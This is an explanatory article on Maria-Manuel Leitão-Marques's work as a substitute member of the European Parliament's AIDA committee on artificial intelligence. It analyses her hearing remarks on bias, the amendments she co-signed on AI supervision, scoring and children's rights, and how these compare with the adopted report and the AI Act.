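# Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques and the European Parliament's Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age, 2020–2022

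## What was the AIDA committee, and what was Leitão-Marques's place in it?

Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques is a Portuguese Socialist politician and a former minister for administrative modernisation. From September 2020 to March 2022 she was a substitute member of the European Parliament's Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA). In Parliament, the directly elected assembly of the European Union (EU), she belonged to the Socialists and Democrats, the main cross-national group of the centre-left. AIDA spent eighteen months studying how AI would affect Europe's economy and society. Its main product was a long report by Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). Parliament adopted the report as a resolution in May 2022.

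Her formal role in the committee was modest. She spoke at hearings and signed amendments with other Socialists, but she did not chair the committee or draft its report. Parliamentary committees do most things collectively, so working out what one member thought or changed takes some knowledge of how the committee operated.

### Why Parliament set it up

Most of Parliament's committees are permanent ("standing"), each with its own field of law. A special committee is temporary. Under Rule 207 of the February 2020 rules of procedure (European Parliament, 2020), Parliament can create one at any time on a proposal from the Conference of Presidents, where the group leaders meet. Parliament must set the committee's tasks, size and term in the same decision. The term cannot exceed twelve months unless Parliament extends it before it runs out.

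Under the same rule, special committees cannot deliver opinions to other committees. An opinion is the usual way for one committee to give its views on a file that another is handling. The limit mattered for AIDA because the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, while AIDA was sitting. AIDA could comment on the Act in its own report, but it could not send an opinion to the committees that would amend the proposal.

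The committee resulted from a bargain among group leaders. Agence Europe's *MEPs are struggling to agree on creation of special committees*, a February 2020 news report, credits the idea to Klaus Welle, Parliament's secretary-general, and Antonio Tajani, its former president, who had earlier suggested a working group on digital issues. Manfred Weber, the leader of the EPP, adopted the idea and also pressed for a committee on cancer. The leaders of the three most powerful groups then agreed on a package of three committees. The group chairs settled the details on 11 June. Renew Europe, the liberal group, had wanted the AI committee to cover digital business too but did not succeed, according to Agence Europe's *Group chairs reach agreement on special committees*.

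Parliament took the formal decision a week later, on 18 June 2020, a date given in MediaLaws' *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence*. The vote was 574 to 41, with 72 abstentions. The summary in the European Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence* sets out what the 33 members were to do:

- analyse the future impact of AI on the EU economy, sector by sector, from skills, employment and health to defence, energy and e-government;
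- investigate the challenges of deploying AI and its contribution to business value and growth;
- analyse the strategies of countries outside the EU.

At the end of its work, the committee had to give the standing committees an evaluation setting out common medium- and long-term objectives for the EU, and a roadmap for reaching them. It was to start from a set of Commission papers, including the 2020 White Paper on AI.

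This mandate concerns the economy and Europe's place in the world. Fundamental rights are not among its three tasks, though they soon came up. At the first meeting, in September 2020, the members elected Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from Renew Europe, as chair by acclamation. In the European Parliament's press release on that meeting, *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work*, Tudorache named as a first priority AI that serves citizens' wellbeing, which he explained as respect for their rights, the removal of bias, and thriving business. Two of the four vice-chairs were Socialists, Miapetra Kumpula-Natri of Finland and Birgit Sippel of Germany.

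Parliament extended the committee's mandate from twelve months to eighteen. The mandate ended on 23 March 2022, the day after the committee voted on its report.

### From draft to resolution

AIDA's report was an own-initiative report, meaning one that Parliament writes without a legislative proposal before it. Voss was the rapporteur, the member who drafts the text and steers it to a vote. The European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021) is dated 2 November 2021, and Voss presented it to the committee on 9 November. Nearly all of its 37 pages are a motion for a resolution in numbered paragraphs. Its core is six case studies, which follow the main topics of the committee's public hearings: health, the Green Deal (the EU's climate programme), external policy and security, competitiveness, the future of democracy, and the labour market. The draft opens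 with a lot about a global technology race, an emphasis that drew criticism.

Members then had until noon on 16 December to propose changes. Their amendments fill five volumes, dated 21 December 2021, and are numbered up to 1,384.

Voting on that many competing changes one at a time would be impractical, so the rapporteur negotiates compromise amendments with the shadow rapporteurs. These are the members who follow the report for the other groups, as Andrus Ansip did for Renew Europe. Each compromise amendment replaces a set of rival proposals with one agreed text. The committee votes on the compromise first, and if it passes, the amendments it covers lapse.

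On 22 March 2022, the members adopted every compromise amendment in the morning, and all the amendments these covered lapsed, according to the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal de la réunion du mardi 22 mars 2022* (2022), the French minutes of the meeting. A lapsed amendment has not been voted down, and the compromise may include all, some or none of its wording. The only way to find out what became of the changes Leitão-Marques signed is to compare them with the final text.

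The text changed between November and March. Voss's draft described digital tools as a growing instrument of manipulation "in the hands of authoritarian states and their proxies". The summary of the committee's version, in the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, lists "some corporate actors" alongside autocratic governments. The committee's report also corrected the draft's estimate of what AI would add to the world economy by 2030, from more than 11 billion euros to 11 trillion. The minutes do not identify who asked for either change.

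In the afternoon the committee adopted the whole report by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The full Parliament debated it on the morning of 3 May 2022 and voted later that day. The contents list of the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 3 maja 2022 r* (2023), the Polish edition of the official minutes, lists 35 roll-call votes on the report. Of these, 34 concerned single paragraphs, parts of paragraphs or amendments, and the last concerned the resolution as a whole, which passed by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions.

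The table shows the committee's roll call alongside the group totals for the final plenary vote. The plenary totals come from *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, a page on HowTheyVote.eu, which compiles Parliament's voting records. Each cell gives votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Political group | Committee, 22 March 2022 | Plenary, 3 May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| European People's Party | 9 / 0 / 0 | 155 / 0 / 0 |
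| Socialists and Democrats | 6 / 0 / 0 | 132 / 0 / 1 |
| Renew Europe | 5 / 0 / 0 | 95 / 1 / 0 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 3 / 0 / 0 | 63 / 0 / 2 |
| Identity and Democracy | 0 / 0 / 3 | 22 / 2 / 34 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 0 / 0 / 3 | 3 / 0 / 51 |
| The Left | 0 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 26 / 8 |
| Non-attached members | 2 / 0 / 0 | 25 / 5 / 6 |
| Total | 25 / 2 / 6 | 495 / 34 / 102 |

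The four groups from the centre-right to the Greens passed the report both times, almost without dissent. Such broad support fits a text built out of compromises, and it makes a member's vote in favour weak evidence of their view of any particular paragraph.

The resulting resolution states Parliament's position. Parliament can use such a resolution to call on the Commission to propose or change something, or to ask national governments to revise their AI strategies, as it did here, but the resolution binds neither. It did not amend the AI Act, which went through its own procedure and became law as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. In a statement carried by IEU Monitoring, Ansip, whose group supported the report, called it "a good vision paper", which seems a fair description of its legal weight. Any effect it had came through people who took up its ideas elsewhere.

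### What a substitute member could do

Leitão-Marques was a substitute member of AIDA from 14 September 2020 to 23 March 2022, effectively the committee's entire existence. A substitute may attend meetings, speak and table amendments like a full member, but votes only in place of an absent full member.

The minutes of the 22 March meeting, for example, list five substitutes as attending. Three of them voted on the final text of the report. Damian Boeselager of the Greens voted in favour, and Pernando Barrena Arza and Sandra Pereira of The Left cast the only two votes against. The other two substitutes, Karol Karski and Alessandro Panza, did not vote.

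Leitão-Marques did not vote on the report in committee. She is not among the six Socialists in the roll call, and the 33 votes cast match the committee's 33 seats, so there was no empty place for her to fill. She is also missing from the attendance list, but that is weaker evidence, because Dan Nica, Karlo Ressler and three others who voted that day are missing from it too. The published roll call covers the final vote but not the morning's votes on amendments. Her absence from the roll call is not a sign that she disagreed with the report, because a substitute has no vote when the full members attend.

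Every member can vote in plenary, whatever their place in a committee. The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2022) list Leitão-Marques among the later speakers in the debate on the morning of 3 May. She spoke in her own name, while Brando Benifei spoke for the Socialist group. No Socialist voted against the resolution that afternoon, so neither did she. Of the group's 145 members, 132 voted in favour, one abstained and twelve did not vote. These totals do not show which she did, but a vote in favour is by far the most likely, since she had spoken in the debate.

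While she sat on AIDA, Leitão-Marques also held a more senior post as a vice-chair of the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection. That committee deals with legislation and was one of the permanent committees for which AIDA's evaluation was intended.

Her earlier career explains some of her interest in the subject. Her academic background was in law and economics at the University of Coimbra. She then served in two Portuguese governments, as secretary of state for administrative modernisation from 2007 to 2011 and as minister for the same field from 2015 to 2019. Administrative modernisation largely means changing how public offices deal with citizens, often by digital means. She had therefore spent about eight years in charge of something close to e-government, which was near the end of AIDA's list of sectors.

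### How to read the record

The official papers name Leitão-Marques far more often than they quote her. Minutes list speakers in order and note when a member spoke on behalf of a group, but they do not report what anyone said. An entry in the minutes is good evidence that she took part in a debate, but establishing what view she took requires a recording, a transcript or something she published herself.

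Amendments have the opposite weakness, because they record the wording but not who wrote it. Amendment 826, for example, was to paragraph 104 of Voss's draft, on the supervision of future AI rules. The European Parliament's *Alterações 826* (2021), the Portuguese edition of that volume, lists five names under it: Ibán García Del Blanco, Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, Adriana Maldonado López, Leitão-Marques and Sven Mikser. Any of the five, or an adviser, may have written it. Leitão-Marques's signature shows that she was willing to support the text in public, but not that the idea was hers or that she cared about it more than the other four did.

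The order of the names may hint at who wrote each amendment. It isn't alphabetical, since Leitão-Marques comes after Maldonado López in amendment 826. This is clearer in amendment 1110, on moving knowledge from AI research into business, which lists Eva Kaili, Kumpula-Natri, Ivo Hristov, Mikser and Leitão-Marques, in that order. That amendment appears in the European Parliament's *a digitális korban a mesterséges intelligenciáról*, the Hungarian edition of the last volume. The most likely reason Kaili is first is that the amendment came from Kaili's office, but no rule requires this, and the first position could as easily reflect seniority or who filed the form. If the order does indicate authorship, Leitão-Marques, fourth in amendment 826 and last in amendment 1110, looks more like a supporter of both amendments than their author.

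Amendment 1109, which would have deleted the same paragraph on knowledge transfer, has two signatories and is marked "on behalf of The Left Group". Amendments 826 and 1110 have no such line, so they represent the position of the five Socialists who signed them, not of the Socialist group, even if the group's negotiators later defended the same ideas in the compromise talks.

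## What did she say about AI in the hearings and in public?

A member's remarks in a hearing are more clearly her own than a joint amendment, although her group may still influence them. The minutes of seven AIDA meetings in 2021 list Leitão-Marques as a speaker at four. The subjects were law and consumer prices (14 January), the Green Deal (27 January), democracy (15 April) and bias (30 November). *Navigating the AI frontier* (Chiappetta, 2023), a study of how the committee's members talked about AI, reports that it held 30 hearings in all, so she may have spoken at others.

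Chiappetta's study also summarises what Leitão-Marques said on 30 November. For the other three meetings, the minutes record her name and the subject but not what she said.

### Her point about bias

The hearing on AI and bias took place four weeks after the date of Voss's draft report and about two weeks before the deadline for amendments. Members had not treated bias as a central topic at first, but according to Chiappetta, they gave it a separate hearing because of what experts had told them.

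Leitão-Marques spoke in the second of two panels, on accountability for algorithms and the governance of data. The experts were Nathalie Nevejans, who held a research chair in responsible AI, Dana Rao, a senior lawyer at the software company Adobe, and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a professor at Northeastern University. The European Parliament's *Procès-verbal, Réunion du 30 novembre 2021* (2021), the French minutes, lists her second among eight members, after Pilar del Castillo Vera of the EPP.

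Leitão-Marques said that bias can come from training data that does not represent the population, but that racism and sexism in society can still appear in a system's results even when the data is representative. Chiappetta paraphrases her without quoting her, so her wording and any examples she gave are missing.

The two problems need different remedies, as two examples (not hers) show. A face-recognition system trained mostly on photographs of white men will make more mistakes with everyone else, and a more varied set of photographs should help. But if an employer has favoured men for decades, a system trained on a complete record of its hiring decisions will learn to favour men, even though the record represents those decisions accurately. Somebody has to decide that the system should not repeat the pattern, because more data of the same kind won't fix it. If Leitão-Marques was right,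 a rule that only required representative data would leave much of the problem in place.

Kosma Złotowski of the European Conservatives and Reformists took a different view in the hearing's first panel. He questioned whether a decision based on objective, well-structured data could count as discriminatory at all, and suggested that rejecting such decisions because they favoured some groups might amount to "manipulating the technology" to suit a political view. According to Chiappetta, Leitão-Marques held that the outcome could be racist or sexist even when the data was sound. She spoke later than Złotowski that evening, but Chiappetta does not indicate that she was replying to him.

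The account doesn't attribute any remedy to her either, though other members proposed some. Elena Kountoura of The Left wanted a duty to report, explain or justify decisions made by algorithms. Kim Van Sparrentak of the Greens asked whether some decisions should require a human who can explain them, with no reliance on an algorithm.

Pernando Barrena Arza of The Left raised the use of AI by public authorities, the subject closest to Leitão-Marques's work as a minister. Barrena Arza cited an Austrian system that scored people on their job prospects and Dutch algorithms that penalised people, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods, according to how likely they seemed to have committed benefit fraud. Chiappetta reports no comment from Leitão-Marques on either case.

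### How Chiappetta studied the hearings

Chiappetta used critical discourse analysis, which examines how speakers frame their arguments and what their language implies about power. The analysis covered the verbatim transcripts of two hearings, the one on bias and one on data strategy from 30 September 2021. Together they lasted 3.3 hours and involved 24 members. Chiappetta analysed 18 statements from the first and 24 from the second, sorting them with eleven codes under the themes of risk, bias and regulation.

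The members saw AI as both a danger and a source of innovation, and most of them distrusted it. They broadly agreed that AI systems can discriminate and that public authorities should regulate them. Chiappetta also concludes that the members had a limited understanding of AI and that some thought of it as sentient.

The evidence that MEPs believed AI was sentient looks thin. Gilles Lebreton of Identity and Democracy asked whether AI could now create its own selection criteria and so produce a bias of artificial origin. This was a reasonable question, because a machine-learning system can pick up criteria that nobody wrote into it without being conscious. Adriana Maldonado López, a Socialist colleague of Leitão-Marques, was confident that AI systems could correct their own biases. That may be too optimistic, but it doesn't imply that she thought they were sentient.

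Chiappetta's study is fairly favourable to Leitão-Marques, naming her among the members who understood where the risk of discrimination comes from. In that passage, Chiappetta credits Leitão-Marques only with pointing to datasets and the training of algorithms, and credits Kountoura with pointing to existing inequality. But in an earlier summary, Chiappetta reports that Leitão-Marques also mentioned racism and sexism in society. The earlier summary is more detailed and probably the better guide to what Leitão-Marques said.

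The study is a narrow basis for describing her views because it covers a single intervention. The European Parliament's *Procès-verbal, Réunion du 30 septembre 2021* (2021) does not list her among the speakers or attendees at the data strategy hearing. Chiappetta also warns that party politics shape members' questions, which may not reflect their personal views. The Socialist group stressed human rights and non-discrimination, so any Socialist might have raised bias. The distinction between unrepresentative data and an unequal society is more specific than the group's position, which makes it somewhat more likely that the point was her own.

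### The other hearings

On 14 January 2021 the committee heard four academics. Francesca Lagioia worked on law and information technology. Nicolas Petit had recently written on models for regulating AI, and Giacomo Calzolari on protecting consumers from higher prices caused by AI. At the request of Parliament's legal affairs committee, Giovanni Sartor had studied the algorithms that filter or moderate online content.

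Seven members then spoke, one from each political group, and Leitão-Marques was the Socialist. The European Parliament's *Procès verbal, Réunion du 14 janvier 2021* (2021) lists two other Socialists as present, Kumpula-Natri and Kaili. Her group evidently trusted her with its only turn, although she was a substitute and Kumpula-Natri was a committee vice-chair. The minutes do not mark her as speaking on the group's behalf.

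She had a less prominent turn at the hearing on the Green Deal on 27 January. According to the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal, Réunion du 27 janvier 2021* (2021), she spoke eighth of nine in the second panel, after Maldonado López had already spoken for the Socialist side. The experts in that panel were:

- Lynn Kaack, a researcher at ETH Zurich who chaired Climate Change AI;
- Cathleen Berger, who was responsible for sustainability at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser;
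- Victor Galaz, deputy director of the Stockholm Resilience Centre.

The committee held its 15 April hearing, on AI and the future of democracy, jointly with Parliament's special committee on foreign interference. The European Parliament's *Protokoll, AIDA-INGE-utskottens offentliga utfrågning* (2021), the Swedish edition of the minutes, lists Leitão-Marques ninth of ten speakers in the first panel.

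The European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on 'AI and the Future of Democracy'* (2021) gives a better account of what the experts said on this occasion. Lorena Jaume-Palasí of the Ethical Tech Society argued that disinformation appeals to people through emotion and political loyalty more than through a reasoned belief that it is true. Yannis Theocharis of the Technical University of Munich presented research on social media abuse of politicians, which found that popular women politicians were likely to receive more of it than men, including attacks aimed at their gender. Karen Kornbluh of the German Marshall Fund said that platforms often remove misinformation only after it has gone viral. Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology warned that technology platforms now know more about people than their doctors, lawyers or bankers do.

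Any of this could have prompted a question from Leitão-Marques, but the minutes do not show what she took up.

The same working paper includes a statement from the Socialist group. The group wanted strong evidence before anyone used AI against disinformation, for example through automated replies to hateful posts or prompts that ask users to reconsider their wording. It said such tools could add to legislation but not replace it. It also wanted to classify some AI systems as high-risk, including those intended for the administration of justice and for democratic processes. The statement is unsigned and does not record Leitão-Marques's own contribution, though she may have agreed with all of it.

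She attended a hearing on work and skills on 25 May 2021 but did not speak, according to the European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 25 maj 2021* (2021). The Socialists who spoke were Estrella Durá Ferrandis, Brando Benifei and Milan Brglez. The European Parliament's *Procès-verbal, Réunion du 11 octobre 2021* (2021) does not list her as a speaker or as present at the hearing on transport on 11 October, but its attendance list may be incomplete, as the one for 22 March 2022 was.

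There may well be a full record of what she said at the hearings. Slides on the committee's work in EuroGeographics' *Global challenges of AI* (2021) link to the committee's verbatim reports and to Parliament's webstreaming page. The European Parliament's *AIDA hearing on "AI and Bias"* (2021), the committee's page on the November hearing, links to the recording.

### Speeches in plenary

AI was a small part of her speeches in the full Parliament. Parltrack, a website that tracks Parliament's work, lists 36 speeches from her time on AIDA in *109 Plenary speeches of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES*. Twelve were in debates on Latin America, twelve were in debates on women's rights and gender equality, and only one was in a debate with artificial intelligence in its title.

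That debate, on 19 October 2020, covered six subjects. Three concerned the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which the Commission had not yet proposed. The other three were an ethical framework for AI, civil liability for harm it causes, and intellectual property. The title alone therefore does not show that she talked about AI.

Leitão-Marques spoke in a debate on automated decision-making on 10 February 2020, four months before Parliament created AIDA. The debate's title also refers to consumer protection and the free movement of goods and services, which are matters for the internal market committee, where she was a vice-chair.

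Parltrack lists only one speech by Leitão-Marques under 2020/2266(INI), the file number of Voss's report, which she gave in the debate on the morning of 3 May 2022. The contents list for that sitting, in the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2022), includes explanations of vote on five other reports but none on Voss's, so her speech is the place to look for her opinion of the finished text. Neither list gives the substance of the speech.

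The Socialist group published its position that day in a statement reposted by IEU Monitoring (2022). The group supported the report and the development of "human-centric" AI, and said that AI must benefit people and not just serve a surveillance society. This too is the group's position and not a record of her speech.

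## What did the amendments she signed ask for on supervision and rights?

Leitão-Marques signed five amendments on who should supervise AI in the EU, and they are inconsistent with each other. At the end of 2021, the AI Act was still a proposal, and nobody had decided who would ensure that the 27 member states applied it in the same way.

Paragraph 104 in the European Parliament's English text of Voss's draft calls for an "adequately resourced mechanism" to supervise the coming laws and favours a European AI Board over a "costly new" agency. Such a board is mainly a meeting of national authorities, which coordinate work that each country does for itself, while an agency has its own staff, budget and tasks. Voss wanted the board to include the EU's data protection board, its agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, a consumer group and three standards organisations, among others.

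### An agency, a board or neither

The full texts are in the European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021), the English edition of the volume.

| Amendment | First signatory | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| 826 | Ibán García Del Blanco | Rewrite paragraph 104 to create an agency |
| 832 | Brando Benifei | Rewrite it to drop the preference for a board |
| 833 | Eva Kaili | Rewrite it to create a board, without the remark about a costly agency |
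| 835 | Eva Kaili | Add a paragraph asking for a regulator of algorithmic decisions to be considered |
| 836 | Ibán García Del Blanco | Add a paragraph in favour of an agency |

The agency proposed in amendment 826 would mostly have advised and coordinated. It would have guided national authorities, reviewed their incident reports every year, issued technical guidance and helped small companies comply. Amendment 836 added certification and a "centre of expertise" for researchers and industry.

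Some of these requests resembled parts of Parliament's 2020 resolution on AI ethics. According to Parltrack's summary, that resolution would have the Commission ensure consistent risk assessment, cooperate with national supervisors and act as a centre of expertise. García Del Blanco had been its rapporteur, so amendments 826 and 836 were probably his.

The more ambitious Amendment 835 would have asked the Commission and the member states to consider a European regulator for AI and algorithmic decision-making. The regulator would start with a risk matrix that sorts systems by type of algorithm and field of use, according to the harm they could do to citizens. The field matters because similar software might recommend films or sort benefit claims, and a mistake about benefits can leave somebody without money for rent.

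The regulator would also investigate suspected violations of rights, in response to a complaint or to evidence from whistle-blowers, journalists or independent researchers. It could examine a single odd result or a statistical pattern across many decisions. Discrimination often shows up only in the pattern, since a rejected job applicant can't see how the system treated everyone else.

Other regulators could ask the new body for advice on algorithms in their own fields. Citizens who wanted damages but did not know the legal procedures could also use it as a contact point. The aim was to make tort liability, the law on compensation for harm, a more effective check on these systems.

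The proposed regulator's strongest power concerned algorithmic impact assessments, which are reviews of a system's likely effects on people. It would audit the assessments of high-impact systems and then, much like a licensing body, approve or reject their proposed use in sensitive or safety-critical fields. The amendment gives private healthcare as an example. To protect their trade secrets, companies could give the regulator in confidence the information that public bodies would have to publish.

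Somebody seems to have copied this passage from elsewhere, because it compares the process for companies with "the one we proposed for the public sector", and the amendment proposes no such process. The "we" probably refers to the researchers behind Parliament's 2019 study on algorithmic accountability. If so, outside experts wrote the list of duties, and the five Socialists who signed it were endorsing their advice.

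### What her five signatures show

Amendments 826, 832 and 833 would each have replaced the same paragraph, so the committee could have adopted only one of them. Amendment 826 describes an agency as the "most suitable" mechanism, while 833 calls for a board. A member could want both, with an agency doing the daily work and a board of national authorities guiding it, but neither text describes that arrangement. Amendment 832 is ambiguous because it replaces "board" with "body" but keeps Voss's list of members, which would make the new body much like a board.

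Leitão-Marques, Miapetra Kumpula-Natri and Sven Mikser signed all five, though these positions can hardly all have been their first choice. They were probably supporting their colleagues' drafts and giving the group's negotiators room to settle for a board, or for no preference, if the other groups refused an agency. Andrus Ansip and Stéphane Séjourné of Renew Europe did something similar, signing both amendment 830, which "strongly prefers" a board, and amendment 831, which drops the preference.

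Her signature on 826 is therefore poor evidence that she was campaigning for an agency. The five amendments together are a little more informative, though she is not the first signatory of any of them. All three rewrites would have removed the remark about cost, and both added paragraphs are in favour of an agency or of the EU considering one. She was probably open to an agency and willing to accept a board.

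### The case against an agency

In amendment 829, Voss and 16 EPP colleagues kept the preference for a board and wanted to add business, research and civil society organisations to it, without voting rights. In amendment 830, Ansip and five other Renew members went further, removing the call for an adequately resourced mechanism and giving private-sector representatives a place on the board.

Both amendments kept the word "costly", while Amendment 826 described an agency as the best value for money. Nobody in this exchange estimated the cost of an agency or of supervision by national authorities. An agency would have needed its own budget, but 27 national authorities also cost money, and companies pay when those authorities interpret the law differently.

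The EPP made a more substantial argument in amendment 837, about the "pacing problem", meaning that technology changes faster than law. Voss and his co-signatories cited what they called the low rate of compliance with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and concluded that controls by courts and regulators after the event "will only scratch the surface". They wanted the EU to add quicker methods, such as standards, certification, public-private partnerships and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under an authority's supervision.

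That is a reasonable argument against relying on enforcement alone, but a weaker one against an agency. The GDPR relies on national authorities coordinated by a European board. If its enforcement has been poor, that could as easily support a stronger central body.

### What became of paragraph 104

The negotiators were late in reaching supervision, which was in the report's fourth chapter. On 10 February 2022, less than six weeks before the committee's vote, they had finished only the first chapter and parts of the second, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, last sticking points of Axel Voss' report debated*.

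They settled the dispute by leaving out the disputed points. Paragraph 127 of the committee's final report (European Parliament, 2022) replaces the old paragraph 104 and, in full, "Calls for consistent EU-wide coordination, implementation and enforcement of AI-related legislation". Most of that wording matches the opening of Ansip's amendment 830, and the phrase "AI-related legislation" matches 832, which Leitão-Marques had signed. The Socialists got the remark about cost removed, as the Greens had also wanted, but they did not get an agency. The final text also omits the call for adequate resources, which Voss's draft and all three Socialist rewrites had included, and the preference for a board that Voss and Ansip had stated.

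Paragraph 129 keeps part of amendment 837, including the pacing problem and the sandboxes, but reverses its emphasis. It calls for "special focus on effective ex post enforcement by courts and regulatory agencies", together with checks beforehand, and omits the amendment's criticism of the GDPR.

The report's section on governance does not include the regulator from amendment 835, but other sections address some of the same problems in other ways. Paragraph 141 suggests that companies assess their own risks and that third parties check whether products conform to the rules. Paragraph 146 would place high-risk systems under strict liability, so a victim would not have to prove fault. Operators of other systems would have to show that they had taken proper care. These liability rules could help a citizen more than a contact point would, because the operator usually holds the evidence of fault.

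### Scoring, platforms and elections

Leitão-Marques's name is more prominent in the amendments on rights. The European Parliament's *Amendements 556* (2021), the French edition of the preceding volume, lists her on more than 40 of the 130 amendments numbered 556 to 685. Her name comes first on seven of them, each time with Mikser, Kaili, García Del Blanco, Christel Schaldemose and Adriana Maldonado López, and once also with Benifei. If the order of names is any guide, these seven probably came from her office. They vary in importance, and one only deletes the word "three" from a heading, a change that the committee made.

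Amendment 566, the most significant of the seven, dealt with citizen scoring, in which an authority rates people on their behaviour and treats them accordingly. Voss's draft criticised large-scale scoring by public authorities. Leitão-Marques and her co-signatories extended the criticism to scoring by private companies and individuals, and added that scoring harms privacy as well as autonomy. They also wanted to ban European companies from selling biometric systems, which identify people by their faces or other physical features, to authoritarian governments for uses that would be illegal in the EU.

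Paragraph 89 of the committee's report includes both additions on scoring, which are use "by private companies or individuals" and "loss of autonomy and privacy". It also mentions discrimination and border control, as does amendment 565, which she co-signed with Benifei as first signatory. The report leaves out the ban on sales. It condemns such sales and recalls that EU export controls cover the technology, so companies can still apply for a licence.

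A smaller change concerned large online platforms. The draft warned that their knowledge of users threatened national sovereignty, democracy and fundamental rights. Amendment 574, from the six Socialists and again with her name first, added citizens' autonomy to that list. Paragraph 90 includes autonomy but drops sovereignty. The same paragraph warns of an "imbalance of power", an idea from amendment 576, which she also signed.

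She also co-signed several amendments on elections. One, amendment 584, described an app that makes each user slightly less inclined to vote. The effect on any one person might be too small to violate their rights, but the combined effect could change an election result. The committee's report does not include this example, though paragraph 97 makes the general point that regulators should consider harm to society as well as to individuals. In amendment 579, Ivo Hristov, Leitão-Marques and three others wanted the EU to consider a complete ban on deepfakes (realistic fake videos) in political advertising. Paragraph 91 lists deepfakes as a danger and calls for strong transparency obligations, but does not mention a ban.

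### Bias

Of the seven amendments on which her name appears first, two concerned bias, the subject of her remarks at the November hearing. Voss's draft had attributed part of the problem to data protection rules so strict that developers lacked training data. Amendment 597 removed that claim and added a different cause, that sorting people into a small number of categories can be biased in itself. For example, if a form has only two boxes, collecting more forms won't correct the error for a person who fits neither.

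The committee dropped the complaint about data protection but did not take up the point about categories. Paragraph 93 of its text still lists a limited volume of data as a cause of bias, which is closer to the Greens' amendment 600 than to hers.

In the next paragraph of the draft, Voss had already doubted whether more diverse data could cure biases that come from society, and had concluded that no algorithm is completely impartial. Leitão-Marques drew essentially the same distinction at the hearing four weeks later, so she may have taken it from his text rather than thought of it herself. Amendment 609 added that, because no algorithm is impartial, algorithms are not suitable for every task.

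This was one of the more restrictive ideas for which her name was listed first, and paragraph 94 does not include it. The negotiators also removed the sentence about impartiality that it depended on. Their text puts more weight on poor data, states that "AI biases can sometimes be corrected" and recommends technical controls. Some of it matches other amendments she had signed. The "different control layers" correspond to amendment 608, led by García Del Blanco, and the hope that AI can promote equal rights to amendment 603, led by Kumpula-Natri.

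She signed four competing versions of that paragraph. Amendments 603, 608 and 612 would have deleted the sentence about impartiality that 609 builds on. As on supervision, it is therefore hard to tell her position from her signatures alone, but on bias she is the first signatory of 609, which is some reason to take that version as hers.

### Children and workers

The committee's report largely reflects the amendments on children. Voss's draft mentioned surveillance at school only briefly, in a paragraph mostly about workers. Benifei, Leitão-Marques and seven other Socialists proposed a separate paragraph in amendment 662, and nearly all of its wording appears in paragraph 81 of the report, which warns that AI in schools is "undermining the fundamental rights of children". The same paragraph requires special protection for children in the development of AI, much as she and six colleagues had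 requested in amendment 664.

In Amendment 578, Kumpula-Natri, Leitão-Marques and four others warned that AI systems could manipulate children's behaviour, relationships and opinions, and asked for the child's best interests to be a primary consideration. They proposed this for the chapter on democracy, whose final version does not mention children.

According to the European Parliament's *Amendements 1* (2021), Leitão-Marques also co-signed the Socialists' additions to the list of laws and documents that opens the resolution. These were the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which protects personal data. All three appear in the adopted resolution, published in Polish as the European Parliament's *Sztuczna inteligencja w epoce cyfrowej* (2022). The Left had separately proposed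 Article 16 and the UNESCO text, so those two had support from more than one group. Such references create no duties, but they give later readers a legal context for the text.

The committee's report is much tougher on surveillance at work than the draft, in which Voss was "concerned" about it. Paragraph 80 of the report condemns it and adds that "this practice should not be allowed". That demand matches amendment 656, which eight Socialists signed. Leitão-Marques, whose name usually appears with theirs, did not sign it. She co-signed amendment 657, which gave the degree of intrusion, the indiscriminate effect and the lack of safeguards as reasons for the concern. Paragraph 80 includes all three.

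She did not sign Amendment 656, which may be an oversight. She was the first signatory of Amendment 661, which warned that AI, particularly monitoring, could widen the imbalance of power between employers and employees. Paragraph 80 omits that warning and focuses on privacy, dignity and mental health.

### Human dignity

An amendment from before AIDA existed gives a more general idea of how she approached these questions. Parltrack's *6 Amendments of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2020/2013(INI)* (2020) records it on 5 June 2020 in the internal market committee, which was preparing an opinion on AI and international law. The amendment makes human dignity "the ultimate pattern of control" in interpreting and applying the law on AI, meaning that when a rule is unclear, a court or regulator should choose the reading that respects people's dignity. Parltrack does not show whether anyone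 else signed the amendment or whether the committee adopted it.

The principle would be hard to apply by itself, since people disagree about what dignity requires. Another of the six amendments was more concrete. It would have kept COVID-19 contact-tracing apps voluntary and their data anonymous, barred companies and the police from using the data, and required the apps to stop working after the pandemic.

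AIDA's report ranks dignity lower. Paragraph 137 lists it as a mandatory principle alongside avoiding harm and protecting the democratic process, rather than making it the final test.

### What the AI Act set up instead

The AI Act became law in 2024 without an independent agency. National authorities supervise most AI systems, and a European AI Board with one representative from each member state coordinates the authorities. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The fundamental rights and cybersecurity agencies and the three standards organisations, which Voss had wanted on the board, have permanent seats in a separate advisory forum.

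This is closer to Voss's paragraph 104 than to amendment 826. Still, the AI Office has staff and enforcement powers at EU level, which a board alone would have lacked. It does not have the independence that amendment 826 also called for, because it is part of the Commission.

Amendment 835 asked for a general power to approve or reject sensitive uses after auditing an impact assessment. No EU body has that power. The Act requires public bodies and some companies to assess how certain high-risk systems will affect fundamental rights and to notify the national authority of the results, but they do not need its approval.

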